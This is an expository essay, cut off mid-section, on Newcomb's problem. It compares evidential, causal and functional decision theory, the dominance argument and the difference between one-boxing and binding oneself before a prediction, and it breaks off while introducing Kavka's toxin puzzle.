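# One-boxing in Newcomb's problem when the predictor models how you decide, and how it differs from commitment

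## Newcomb's problem and the terms of the dispute

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. An agent faces two boxes. One holds a thousand dollars, and the other, which is closed, holds either a million dollars or nothing. She may take only the closed box or take both. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast her choice. If it predicted that she would take only the closed box, it put the million inside, and if it predicted that she would take both, it left the closed box empty. Philosophers call taking only the closed box one-boxing and taking both two-boxing. Each choice has a short, plausible argument in its favor, but the two arguments cannot both be right.

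Suppose the predictor made its forecast by modelling how the agent makes decisions. Some philosophers think she can then rationally leave the thousand dollars behind, even if she never committed herself to doing so. Others think she could have secured the million only before the forecast, and that once she is at the boxes she should take both. Several of the disagreements come from people answering slightly different questions, so it helps to state the problem exactly before weighing these views.

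William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle in 1960 and never published it. Benford (2010), a physicist who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb invented it to test his own ideas and would take only the closed box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about the puzzle from a mutual friend, the Princeton mathematician Martin Kruskal, at what Nozick called "the most consequential party I have attended" (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002). Nozick discussed it in his dissertation and then in his 1969 essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", which began the philosophical literature on the problem.

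### The boxes and the order of events

Nozick restated the problem five years later in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, when Gardner let him use his *Scientific American* column to reply to readers' letters. In this version, the predictor is a being who has already correctly forecast many people's choices, including the agent's own. Nozick suggests imagining the being as a graduate student from another planet who is checking a theory of human psychology.

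The predictor first examines the agent, in Nozick's version by measuring the state of her brain, and uses the result to forecast what she will do. It then fills the closed box or leaves it empty. Only then, the agent deliberates at the boxes and chooses. She knows all these rules, and the predictor knows that she knows them. Nozick also stipulated that the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects her to choose by a coin toss or some other random event.

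The payoffs are these:

| | The predictor put in the million | The predictor left the box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out that both boxes were opaque in the original essay and that Nozick put no number on the predictor's accuracy. Most later versions make the thousand dollars visible and give a figure for the accuracy, but neither change alters the payoff table. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use a predictor who has been right 99% of the time.

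### Two calculations from one table

In each column of the table, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether the million is in the box or not. An option *dominates* another when it does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Under a very old principle of choice, the agent should take the dominant option, which here is two-boxing. She can apply this principle without knowing how accurate the predictor is.

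Everyone agrees that the dominance principle needs some restriction. A student might argue that she will either pass the exam or fail it, that in either case she would have been happier without revising, and that she should therefore not revise. The argument fails because revising helps to bring about the pass. Dominance reasoning is therefore safe only when the states are independent of the acts, and the parties to Newcomb's problem disagree about what kind of independence is needed. Nozick held that the acts must not influence the states. Newcomb's problem meets this condition, since nothing the agent does at the boxes can change their contents. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner wanted a stricter condition, that the act should not even be *evidence* about the state. Newcomb's problem does not meet that condition, so on their view dominance reasoning does not apply to it.

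The dominance disappears if the same four payoffs are grouped by whether the forecast was right or wrong. If it was right, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000. If it was wrong, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields nothing. Neither choice is better in both cases, so the agent has to consider probabilities.

Write R for the probability that the predictor is right about her, whichever choice she makes. If she takes one box, she gets a million with probability R and nothing otherwise:

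one box: 1,000,000 × R

If she takes both, she gets $1,000 with probability R and $1,001,000 with probability 1 − R:

two boxes: 1,000 × R + 1,001,000 × (1 − R) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × R

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000 × R exceeds 1,001,000, that is, when R exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy, one-boxing is worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

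The arithmetic treats each extra dollar as worth the same as the last. The cutoff is different for someone who values the second half-million much less than the first. William Riker, a political scientist who wrote in to the column, suspected that one-boxers and two-boxers differ only in how they value money. Nozick replied that two people can agree about every ordinary gamble and still disagree about Newcomb's boxes.

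A less visible assumption is that the predictor is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose it is right about a share R₁ of one-boxers and a share R₂ of two-boxers. The condition for one-boxing then becomes R₁ + R₂ > 1.001. Now imagine a predictor who puts a million in every closed box, in a town where nine people in ten one-box. It is right 90% of the time, but R₁ is 1 and R₂ is 0, so R₁ + R₂ is only 1 and the predictor's record gives nobody a reason to leave the thousand behind. When people call the predictor reliable, then, they have to mean that it is reliable about each group.

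The calculation with R follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT), on which one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. In 1969 most philosophers knew decision theory in Richard Jeffrey's version, which weights each payoff by its probability given that one performs the act. According to the *Preface to this edition* (2016) in the reissued *Rational Decision and Causality*, Nozick framed his problem as a conflict between Jeffrey's theory and dominance.

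*Causal decision theory* (CDT) holds that one should choose the act with the best expected effects. It too multiplies payoffs by probabilities and adds them up. The difference, as Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, explains it, lies in what the agent may take as her list of states and in which probabilities she attaches to them. CDT requires states that are wholly beyond her control, and it weighs them by how likely she thinks they are, full stop. EDT accepts any exhaustive list of states and weighs them by how likely they are *given* the act in question. In symbols, with u(a, s) for the value of doing a in state s:

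EDT: V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s)

In Newcomb's problem the states beyond the agent's control are a full box and an empty one. Let p be her probability that the box is full. CDT uses the same p for both acts:

one box: 1,000,000 × p

two boxes: 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out ahead by exactly $1,000, whatever p is. This is the dominance argument over again in the language of expected value.

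A CDT agent can two-box while accepting the predictor's record and having no hope of outwitting it. Nozick stressed in Gardner's column that someone who accepts the dominance argument fully expects to go home with $1,000. Suppose an agent is certain that she will two-box and faces a predictor with 99% accuracy. She should put the chance of a full box at 1%, so CDT values her two-boxing at $11,000, as does EDT. The theories disagree about the value of one-boxing, the option she is not going to take. EDT puts it at $990,000, because if she one-boxes, the box is very probably full. CDT puts it at $10,000, because the box in front of her is very probably empty and would stay empty if she took only that box.

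The economist William Bamberger made the two-boxer's case against one-boxing in one of the few letters that tried to explain what the other side had got wrong. He wrote that the one-boxer compares the average payoffs of people who take one box and people who take two, when the question is what this particular person would get from each option. I think that describes the disagreement fairly but doesn't settle it, because the one-boxer can reply that the averages are the best guide this person has.

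### Act, disposition, policy and procedure

Both calculations rate acts. Much of the later argument is about whether acts are the right thing to rate, and an everyday case shows what else could be rated.

On her way to the station, Marta turns back to check that she locked the front door, though she clearly remembers locking it. The door is locked, and she misses her train.

Her *act* is what she did that morning, and it was a mistake. Her *disposition* is her standing tendency to turn back and check. She may have picked it up from an anxious father without choosing it. It may also have prevented a burglary years ago, in which case it is a good tendency even though it made her miss a train today. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe, such as "turn back if I can't remember turning the key, and walk on if I can". To judge a policy, one has to consider all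 the mornings it covers, including those that never happen. Her *decision procedure* is the process that takes her beliefs and goals (what she remembers, when the train leaves, how much she fears burglars) and produces an act. The same process decides whether she goes back for an umbrella, so changing it would change many of her policies at once.

A verdict on one of these doesn't automatically apply to the others. Marta's friends can be glad she is a careful person and still tell her she was foolish this morning.

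The same gap between a good disposition and a rational act appears in Newcomb's problem. The predictor filled the box before the agent acted, so it relied on her dispositions or the workings of her decision procedure. One can therefore consistently say that a disposition to one-box is worth having, because predictors reward it, and that each act of one-boxing throws away $1,000. To say that a good disposition also makes the act rational is to make a further claim, which is contested.

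Under Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever someone runs or models it, including in the predictor's model of her. An FDT agent one-boxes without any earlier promise or precaution. Whether she is right to do so depends on whether this is a legitimate way to think about a choice, which can't be determined from the payoff table.

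Policies hardly matter when the box is closed, because the agent sees the same thing whatever the predictor did. They matter a great deal in the transparent version, where she can see what is in both boxes before choosing. A policy there has to cover both the case where the predictor filled the box and the case where it left the box empty, so she has four possible policies instead of two possible acts.

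### When the question comes up

An agent can ask "what should I do?" at three different moments.

The agent can ask what to do before the prediction is made. What she does then may affect the prediction through ordinary cause and effect, so CDT allows her to try to influence it. If she can make a commitment, meaning a step that fixes her later act and leaves her nothing to decide when the time comes, CDT recommends that she commit to taking one box. A two-boxer can consistently give this advice, because it concerns only the act of committing.

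She can ask once the prediction has been made, while the box is still closed. This is the problem as Nozick posed it. The contents no longer depend causally on anything she does, but she doesn't know what they are, and her choice is still strong evidence about them. She should take both boxes according to CDT, but only the closed one according to EDT and FDT.

If she asks what to do after she has seen what is in the boxes, her choice gives her no new evidence about whether the million is there, so EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes. Anyone who still recommends leaving the thousand needs a reason that holds even when she can see whether the million is there.

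Some of the readers who wrote to Gardner said their choice would depend on whether the predictor made its forecast before or after they began to think about the problem. If the forecast came before, they would take both boxes, because their deliberation could no longer affect it. If it came after, they would try to settle on one box so that the predictor could detect this. A few hoped to change their minds at the last minute and take both, and Nozick remarked that they underestimated the predictor.

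A defender of FDT denies that last step. A good enough predictor can work out in advance how the agent will deliberate, so its forecast reflects her reasoning even though her reasoning comes later. The reader and the FDT agent may agree about every event and about what causes what, but they disagree about whether the agent, when she decides, should take into account that the predictor has already modelled her reasoning.

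The rest of the dispute depends on whether people who call one-boxing rational mean the disposition to one-box or the act of taking only one box. Advice to become the kind of person who one-boxes is most useful before the prediction. The act comes after the prediction has been made, so an argument for having the disposition does not by itself show that the act is rational.

### How philosophers divide

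In a passage that Benford quotes, Nozick wrote in 1969 that "to almost everyone, it is perfectly clear and obvious what should be done," but that people split almost evenly over which choice was obvious.

Of the first 148 *Scientific American* readers who wrote in to try to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the closed box and 37 would take both. Five proposed some form of cheating, 13 thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, and four argued that no such predictor could exist. These readers chose to write in, so the proportions are a poor guide to what the general public thinks.

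Professional philosophers lean the other way, towards two-boxing. Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, the latest source of figures, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views on a hundred questions. On Newcomb's problem, PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show that 39.0% accept or lean towards two boxes and 31.2% accept or lean towards one, with most of the remainder undecided or giving some other answer. Those percentages cover 1,071 respondents. The other 714, or 40% of those surveyed, skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough to answer.

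Two-boxing has a much larger lead among specialists. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online breakdown by field, reports that 73% of decision theorists favor two boxes and 21% favor one. There were only 48 decision theorists, so a handful of different answers would shift the percentages noticeably, but wouldn't close the gap. The post's author, a convinced one-boxer, thinks the specialists are "astonishingly wrong". The figures could equally mean that the case for two boxes looks better the longer one studies it, or that people who already find causal reasoning natural tend to enter the field. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

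Its question was also short, just "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?" A philosopher who would gladly bind herself to one box before the prediction, and admires people disposed to one-box, would still have to answer "two boxes" if she thinks the act of one-boxing itself wastes a thousand dollars.

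## The case for taking both boxes

Most philosophers who specialize in decision theory would take both boxes and expect to leave with a thousand dollars. They start from the idea that a person weighing a major decision asks, for each act open to her, what would happen if she did it, as Gibbard and Harper observe in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978). Her answers are counterfactual conditionals, sentences of the form "if I were to do this, that would happen".

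When she faces the boxes, she follows the dominance argument and takes both. This leaves her $1,000 better off whether or not the million is there, because nothing she does now will change what is in the closed box.

According to Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), one-boxers rely on a different sort of conditional, the indicative "if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not". A two-boxer can agree that this is almost certainly true, but she denies that it is a reason to take one box. Similarly, "if the barometer drops tonight, there will be a storm" may be true, but holding the needle up would not prevent the storm.

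### A deposit made last Friday

James Joyce, a philosopher who defends CDT, retold the problem without boxes in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes the story in full. On a Monday, a very rich psychologist who knows you well offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday he predicted whether you would take it. If he thought you would refuse, he paid a million dollars into your bank account that day, and if he thought you would accept, he paid in nothing.

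The payoffs match those of the two boxes, with accepting the bill in place of two-boxing, yet many people find refusing the bill much less tempting than one-boxing. I suspect this is because a one-boxer picks up a box and takes it away, so she seems to have done something to get the million. On the pavement, the only thing to pick up is the bill. Your account has had the same balance all weekend, and you keep that balance whatever you say to the psychologist. Joyce adapted the story from one by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, who thought the boxes caused confusions that made one-boxing look better than it is.

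A teller at the bank who could see your balance and wished you well would hope you took the bill if she saw a million, and would hope so even more if she saw nothing. You know what she would advise without knowing what she has seen. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, whom Greene quotes, turn this thought into a "principle of full information": if you can infer that one option would look best to you whatever the full facts turned out to be, you should choose it now.

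This is awkward for anyone who one-boxes because of EDT. She would take the thousand as well once she saw what was in the closed box, so she has a motive not to look. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, calculates the strength of this motive when the predictor is right 90% of the time. She expects to one-box if she doesn't look, which is worth $900,000 on average, and to two-box if she does, which is worth $101,000. She would therefore pay up to $799,000 to avoid a free look at the contents.

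The principle has less force against an agent who follows FDT. As Greene points out, even with the added condition that the acts must not cause the states, the principle requires only that she choose the same way with and without the information. Someone who would refuse the bill even while holding her bank statement satisfies it. Two-boxers think that refusal is stranger still, but they need another argument to show that it is a mistake.

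### The taunt and the reply

One-boxers taunt two-boxers with the question "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" *Newcomb University* quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who compares the certainty that one-boxers will get rich to the certainty that water will wet us and fire will burn. Two-boxers can't blame bad luck for ending up poorer, because anyone who understands the set-up can foresee it. If decision theory is about getting what one wants, they need to explain why they predictably end up with less.

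A quick way to turn the taunt into an argument is to assume that the rational option is the one with the highest average return among people who choose it. Wells objects that this begs the question, since that average is exactly what EDT tells people to maximize. He thinks the taunt works better as an inference from evidence, in which the best explanation for one-boxers ending up richer is that they choose better. Two-boxers then need a better explanation for the difference in wealth, and they think they can give one.

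Joyce imagines two women who meet the psychologist. Irene refuses the bill and is rich, while Rachel accepts it and is not. Irene already had an extra $1,000,000 in her account on Monday morning, so she could finish the day with $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. Rachel's account held nothing extra, so she could finish with $0 or $1,000. Rachel chose the better of her two possible outcomes, while Irene chose the worse of hers. When Irene asks Rachel why she isn't rich, Rachel answers that she is the type who takes the money and the psychologist knew it, so $1,000 was the most she could get. Lewis gives the same reply on behalf of two-boxers: no million was available to them when they chose.

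Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, puts this reply into a dialogue between Erica, who one-boxes, and Chloe, who two-boxes. Chloe wants to compare what the two choices would earn over a long series of games with the same money on offer. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, a one-boxer can expect to find the million in nine games out of ten, and a two-boxer in one out of ten. The average winnings are then:

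| | In the games a one-boxer can expect | In the games a two-boxer can expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the closed box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

The taunt compares Erica's $900,000 with Chloe's $101,000. Chloe thinks this is unfair because their games had different amounts of money in them. If Erica had taken one box in each of Chloe's games, she would have averaged $1,000 less than Chloe did. Erica thinks the comparison is fair. They had the same options and the same evidence, so in her view they faced the same choice, and Chloe could expect poorer games only because of how she chooses. Their disagreement about which comparison measures success is also about whether the contents of the box are part of Chloe's circumstances or a result of how she chooses.

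Wells supports Chloe's side with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts the million in the closed box if he judges that the player has blue eyes, and otherwise leaves it empty. A blue-eyed player who takes only the closed box every month grows rich, while a green-eyed player who takes both makes $1,000 a month. The blue-eyed player's wealth comes from her eyes and is no evidence that she chooses well. She would be richer if she took the thousand too. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor scans brains for some neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells thinks that this property explains the wealth of one-boxers in the same way that blue eyes explain it in Bluecomb, and that the quality of their decisions is not part of the explanation.

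A one-boxer can agree about Bluecomb and still reject the comparison. The observer would keep paying a blue-eyed player who always took both boxes, because he ignores her choices. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that Newcomb's predictor pays people for the choice he expects them to make, however they arrive at it. They also distinguish a predictor who models an agent's reasoning from a bodily condition that merely correlates with her actions. I think Bluecomb is a good parallel if the scan detects a condition of that kind, but a weaker one if the predictor works through the considerations that will move her.

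In a passage Lewis quotes, Gibbard and Harper conclude from two-boxers' poverty that if someone is very good at predicting behavior and richly rewards predicted irrationality, then irrational people will get rich. Lewis prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, because the money arrives before they choose and their choice doesn't cause it. The point also applies outside Newcomb's problem. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a reply to Yudkowsky, describes a case where you are rewarded every time you honestly believe the conclusion of a fallacious argument. You might benefit from being gullible, but the argument would be as bad as before.

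### Wishing to have been a one-boxer

Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel should say yes, since it would be odd to say no given what being the other type has cost her. In a passage that Yudkowsky (2008) quotes at length in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Joyce writes that Rachel can admit it would have been better for her to be a refuser and still hold that a person of either type should take the $1,000, because she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice."

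She isn't contradicting herself, because her wish and her choice concern different days. She wishes she had been a refuser on Friday, when the psychologist assessed her and decided whether to make the deposit, but she doesn't choose until Monday. Even if she could turn herself into a refuser while the psychologist stood there with the bill, the change would come three days too late to affect her balance and would only lose her $1,000. Similarly, the green-eyed player in Bluecomb can wish for blue eyes without thinking that blue-eyed people should turn down money.

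This does not satisfy Yudkowsky, who thinks a rational person may envy someone's genes, if somebody is rewarding genes, but should never envy anyone's mere choices. Irene got her million because the predictor expected her to refuse the extra thousand, whatever her reasoning. Rachel can refuse it too, so his advice to her is "Just do the act you envy."

Rachel can answer Yudkowsky's complaint. If she refuses on Monday, she will have acted as Irene did but still won't have Irene's money, which is what she envied. The complaint is a good one against anybody who says that Irene was paid for something unconnected with her choices. But the predicted refusal and the refusal itself are separate events, and Rachel controls only the refusal on Monday. Yudkowsky and Joyce agree that the two nearly always match. Yudkowsky thinks the match should guide her choice and Joyce thinks it shouldn't, so neither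 can use Rachel's case to refute the other.

Lewis himself doubted that the two-boxers' reply could persuade a one-boxer. He had wanted to show that everyone, whatever their theory of rationality, must admit that a predictor could make irrational people rich. He found instead that a follower of EDT can consistently deny this, at least where the agent knows what to expect.

His proof supposes that the predictor changes sides. From now on he will leave a million only for people he expects to make the choice that is irrational *by EDT's standard*, and he tells them so. Let x be the agent's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and y her probability that it is there given that she takes both. Since $1,000 is a thousandth of a million, EDT condemns one-boxing when x is less than y + 0.001 and condemns two-boxing when x is greater. There are three possibilities:

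- EDT condemns one-boxing. Then the million is waiting for one-boxers, x is close to 1 and y close to 0, and EDT recommends one-boxing after all.
- EDT condemns two-boxing. Then the million is waiting for two-boxers, x is close to 0 and y close to 1, and EDT recommends two-boxing after all.
- The choices tie. Then neither is irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. Both probabilities are close to 0, and two-boxing wins by $1,000.

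No predictor could carry out an announced plan to reward choices that EDT considers irrational, because announcing a large enough reward for a choice makes it rational under EDT. A one-boxer who follows EDT will therefore never have to say, as Rachel does, that she knew the rational choice would leave her poor. Lewis called the result a standoff. He still favored two-boxing and thought the one-boxers' wealth proved nothing, but he accepted that they could consistently think otherwise.

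### Does dominance presuppose causal decision theory?

If the taunt doesn't settle the question, the case for two-boxing has to rest on the dominance argument. Its premise is that two-boxing yields more whether the closed box is full or empty. To check this, we compare the two acts within each column of the payoff table, changing what the agent does while keeping the contents of the box fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is the wrong way to imagine a different choice.

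FDT's defenders describe a CDT agent, Carl, who has faced an absolutely perfect predictor and is leaving with $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken one box, he says that he would have left with nothing and is glad he took both. But in the scenario he describes, the perfect predictor was wrong. Carl imagines a different act while holding fixed everything that led up to it, including the decision procedure that produced the act and the forecast based on that procedure. FDT's defenders think he should instead imagine that the procedure itself had produced a different choice. The predictor's model of it would then have done the same, and the box would have been full. With a perfect predictor, this leaves only two of the table's four outcomes possible, $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, so neither choice dominates the other.

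If they are right, the dominance argument gives CDT no independent support. CDT already requires the agent to use the same probability that the box is full, whichever act she is considering. The dominance argument relies on the same rule without specifying the probability. It will therefore persuade people who already accept the rule, but it gives others no reason to accept its premise.

Yudkowsky and Soares also try to show that the instruction gives bad results elsewhere. In their version of an old story, Death can predict perfectly whether a man named Carl will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and will be waiting in whichever city he chooses. For a dollar, Carl can buy a random coin that Death can't predict, which would give him an even chance of survival. He turns it down, even though he fully believes he will die without it. He treats Death's whereabouts as independent of his own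 choice, so if he gives probability q to Death's being in Damascus, he puts his chance of surviving at q in Aleppo and 1 − q in Damascus. At least one of those is a half or more, so he thinks the coin would be a waste of a dollar.

That is an embarrassing result for the simple form of CDT, but it isn't a counterexample to dominance, since neither city is the better choice regardless of where Death is. A two-boxer could change her theory to handle the Damascus case and keep her argument about the boxes. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) challenge dominance directly with a case where they hold that the best act is causally dominated. A two-boxer will want to know what makes that act best, and if the answer is that people who do it end up better off, she has already replied to that argument.

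The causal side can also support its premise with an argument from outside decision theory. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz, who refereed a version of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, asks the reader to consider a normal box that is in fact empty. Nothing you do affects what is in it. The predictor has tried to forecast your choice, but she has been wrong before. What would happen if you took that box and left the other? The natural answer in English is that you would get an empty box. People who have never heard of CDT talk this way about parcels and fridges. Schwarz adds that how well one-boxers do in the long run is irrelevant here, because the question is what an English sentence means.

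Schwarz concedes that the sentence can have another reading when the predictor is very reliable. On a "backtracking" reading, one reasons from the supposed act back to what must have led to it: if you took only that box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and the million would be there. English allows such readings. *Two-boxing is irrational* borrows the example of someone obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep, who got up at eight and says that if he had got up at six, he would have gone to bed at ten. The paper therefore questions whether Gibbard and Harper's non-backtracking conditionals are the only ones English speakers use, though it grants that they may stipulate what they mean. A two-boxer who stipulates the non-backtracking meaning has a clear premise, but can no longer claim to have taken it from ordinary speech.

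I think Schwarz's answer shows that CDT's defenders didn't make up the premise to suit themselves. It doesn't show that the agent should use the ordinary reading when choosing. Schwarz advises FDT's defenders to stop making claims about what would happen if the agent took one box, and to say instead that she ought to evaluate an act by supposing that FDT recommends it. They could then agree with Lewis about every ordinary conditional concerning the box and still reject his advice.

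*Two-boxing is irrational* raises a different objection, about what a two-boxer is trying to achieve. Once she has decided, she expects to get $1,000. She can't say that she is trying to get the most money, since she believes that she will get more if she one-boxes. Her only distinctive aim is to get more than she *would* if she one-boxed. The paper argues that such an aim can justify an act only if, together with her beliefs, it gives her a target that she can state without a "would". A businessman who wants to make more than his rival would have made, and who thinks that the rival would have made a million, can state his target as "more than a million". The two-boxer thinks the closed box is empty, so her target is "more than nothing", which she can't deny she will get if she one-boxes.

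The two-boxer might say that her target is the thousand dollars she can see. The paper's answer is that she will very probably get at least that much by one-boxing too. But this relies on the indicative conditional "if I one-box, I will get a million", which Lewis had already accepted as true but refused to choose by. The objection therefore assumes the one-boxer's view of which conditionals should guide the choice, just as the dominance argument assumes the two-boxer's.

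## Committing to one box before the prediction

Two-boxers don't object to committing to one box before the prediction. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz calls it "uncontroversial" that someone who learns of the set-up in advance and can commit herself to taking one box should do so.

Suppose that Nadia, who follows CDT, hears on Monday that a predictor will scan her brain on Wednesday and that she will face the boxes on Friday. The predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Nadia knows that if she leaves the matter open, she will take both boxes on Friday. She also has some way of making sure, on Monday, that she will take only the closed one. Her two options on Monday are worth:

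commit to one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000

leave it open: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000

On Friday, EDT assigns these same two figures to one-boxing and two-boxing, but CDT rejects the comparison. CDT can accept it on Monday because Nadia can still affect what goes in the box. If she commits on Monday, the predictor will probably find a one-boxer when it scans her on Wednesday and put the million in. Her commitment affects the scan, and the scan affects the contents of the box, so this reasoning doesn't assume that a choice on Friday makes a difference to what happened on Wednesday.

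The commitment raises the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000 to her, and it costs her the $1,000 she will leave behind on Friday. She should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. Committing would be worthwhile even with a much less accurate predictor. Let b be the chance of a full box if she commits and n the chance if she doesn't. Committing is worth $1,000,000 × b and not committing is worth $1,000,000 × n + $1,000, so she should commit whenever b exceeds n by more than 0.001. If her commitment doesn't affect the prediction, b equals n and committing costs her $1,000.

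### What counts as binding

People use "commit" for anything from a New Year's resolution to a signed contract, and most of these wouldn't help Nadia. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) introduces the strict sense with a story about an apple. Satan cuts the apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time, speeding up so that he finishes within an hour. Eve may eat any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. Each piece seems worth taking, since one more can't turn a finite number into an infinite one. If she is sure that her choice about one piece won't influence her choices about the rest, she takes them all and has to leave.

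Eve can avoid this if she can irrevocably bind herself at the start, say to taking only the first million pieces. She then has no further decisions to make. A plan she can revise doesn't help, because after the millionth piece she will have as good a reason to take another as she had at the start. Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists, don't regard Eve as irrational if she can't bind herself. They write that agents like her suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind."

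The traditional example of binding is Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. Eve's goals don't change, and neither do Nadia's. Nadia wants as much money as possible on both Monday and Friday, but by Friday she can no longer affect some of the outcomes she could affect on Monday.

Meacham (2010) argues in *Binding and Its Consequences* that binding, as Arntzenius and colleagues use the term, must be an extra option, available early on, that takes the agent straight to the outcome her plan would have led to. Nadia could, for instance, give a friend an irrevocable order to collect the closed box on her behalf, and spend Friday elsewhere. Binding can't just be the willpower to stick to a plan, because willpower would not make an agent who follows CDT any richer. If CDT recommends each step of the plan when the time comes, she would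 have taken those steps anyway. If it doesn't, she stops following CDT by carrying out the plan.

A penalty, unlike a binding commitment, leaves Nadia with a decision to make on Friday. Suppose that on Monday she signs a contract to forfeit $5,000 if she takes both boxes. Two-boxing would now gain her $996,000 if the box is full and lose her $4,000 if it is empty. One-boxing is better by $4,000 in either case, so she takes one box, as CDT recommends. Any forfeit above $1,000 would have the same effect. In practice the penalty may work as well as binding, but it changes the decision so that one-boxing is the dominant option. It doesn't show that CDT would ever recommend one-boxing with the original payoffs.

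Eve's binding has to be perfect, because even a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece, independently of the others, would make her certain to slip infinitely often. Nadia has only one later act, so a less reliable method just lowers her expected winnings. If her method fails one time in ten, and the predictor still foresees what she will actually do as accurately as before, her expected winnings are 0.9 × $990,000 + 0.1 × $11,000, or $892,100.

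To benefit from committing, she needs advance notice, a way to bind herself before the prediction, and a predictor who can detect that she has done so. A predictor who relied on a scan from her childhood could not detect it, however accurate his record, because nothing she did on Monday could change the evidence he was using. If he expected her to two-box, binding herself to one box would reduce her winnings from $1,000 to nothing.

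Meacham describes a version of the problem in which the predictor makes the forecast before the agent is born. An agent who follows CDT then has no reason to bind herself to one-boxing, even if she can, and she ends up with $1,000. EDT would still tell her to bind herself, since doing so would be excellent evidence that the million was there. This case blocks the defense of CDT that the two-boxer's smaller payoff, like Eve's expulsion, shows only that she couldn't bind herself, because here she gets the smaller payoff even when she can.

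In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, too, the agent first hears of the predictor when the boxes are in front of her. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, whose proposal Schwarz discusses, thinks people should therefore bind themselves to one box in advance, in case they ever meet such a predictor. If Nadia thought she had one chance in ten thousand of facing the boxes, and the binding would otherwise cost her nothing, it would be worth about $98 to her. Schwarz objects that she might just as easily meet a predictor who rewards people for being two-boxers, in which case the binding would cost her a million dollars.

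### Ending up with one box

On Friday, Nadia leaves with the closed box and most probably a million dollars. Schwarz denies that she has *decided* to one-box, because binding herself on Monday turned her later self into something like an automaton, which carries out a plan without consulting its information or goals. Schwarz concludes that nobody can rationally decide to one-box, though a rational agent may sometimes "end up one-boxing nonetheless."

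A two-boxer can therefore accept Nadia's success without changing their view. She looks like a one-boxer because she left with only one box, but her only decision was on Monday, when she chose to commit, and CDT endorses that choice. By Friday she had no choice to make, so nobody has to judge whether leaving the thousand was a rational one.

Schwarz came to the subject through teaching an undergraduate class in which few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT does. Their argument was that committing to one box makes it likely that the predictor will put in the million. Many of them agreed that this argument would also support taking one box when both boxes were transparent, where EDT recommends taking two. The argument is a good one for Nadia on Monday, but a student who first learns of the problem on Friday can't use it in the same way, because she never made that commitment.

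How far Schwarz's conclusion applies depends on how completely Nadia binds herself. If she sends a friend, she decides nothing on Friday. But if she has trained herself to favor taking one box, and on Friday she weighs the alternatives and chooses to take one box, she is deciding, and we can ask whether she decides well. Schwarz notes that some non-standard theories, such as FDT, result from dropping the requirement that the agent follow her plan blindly. The agent would then choose her act deliberately, because agents disposed to act that way do well. That proposal needs a separate argument, since the uncontroversial case for binding on Monday doesn't establish it.

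### Why an intention is not enough

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) gives a reason to think that Nadia can't skip binding herself and get the million dollars simply by intending, on Monday, to take one box on Friday.

A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get paid, and you can change your mind after you receive the money.

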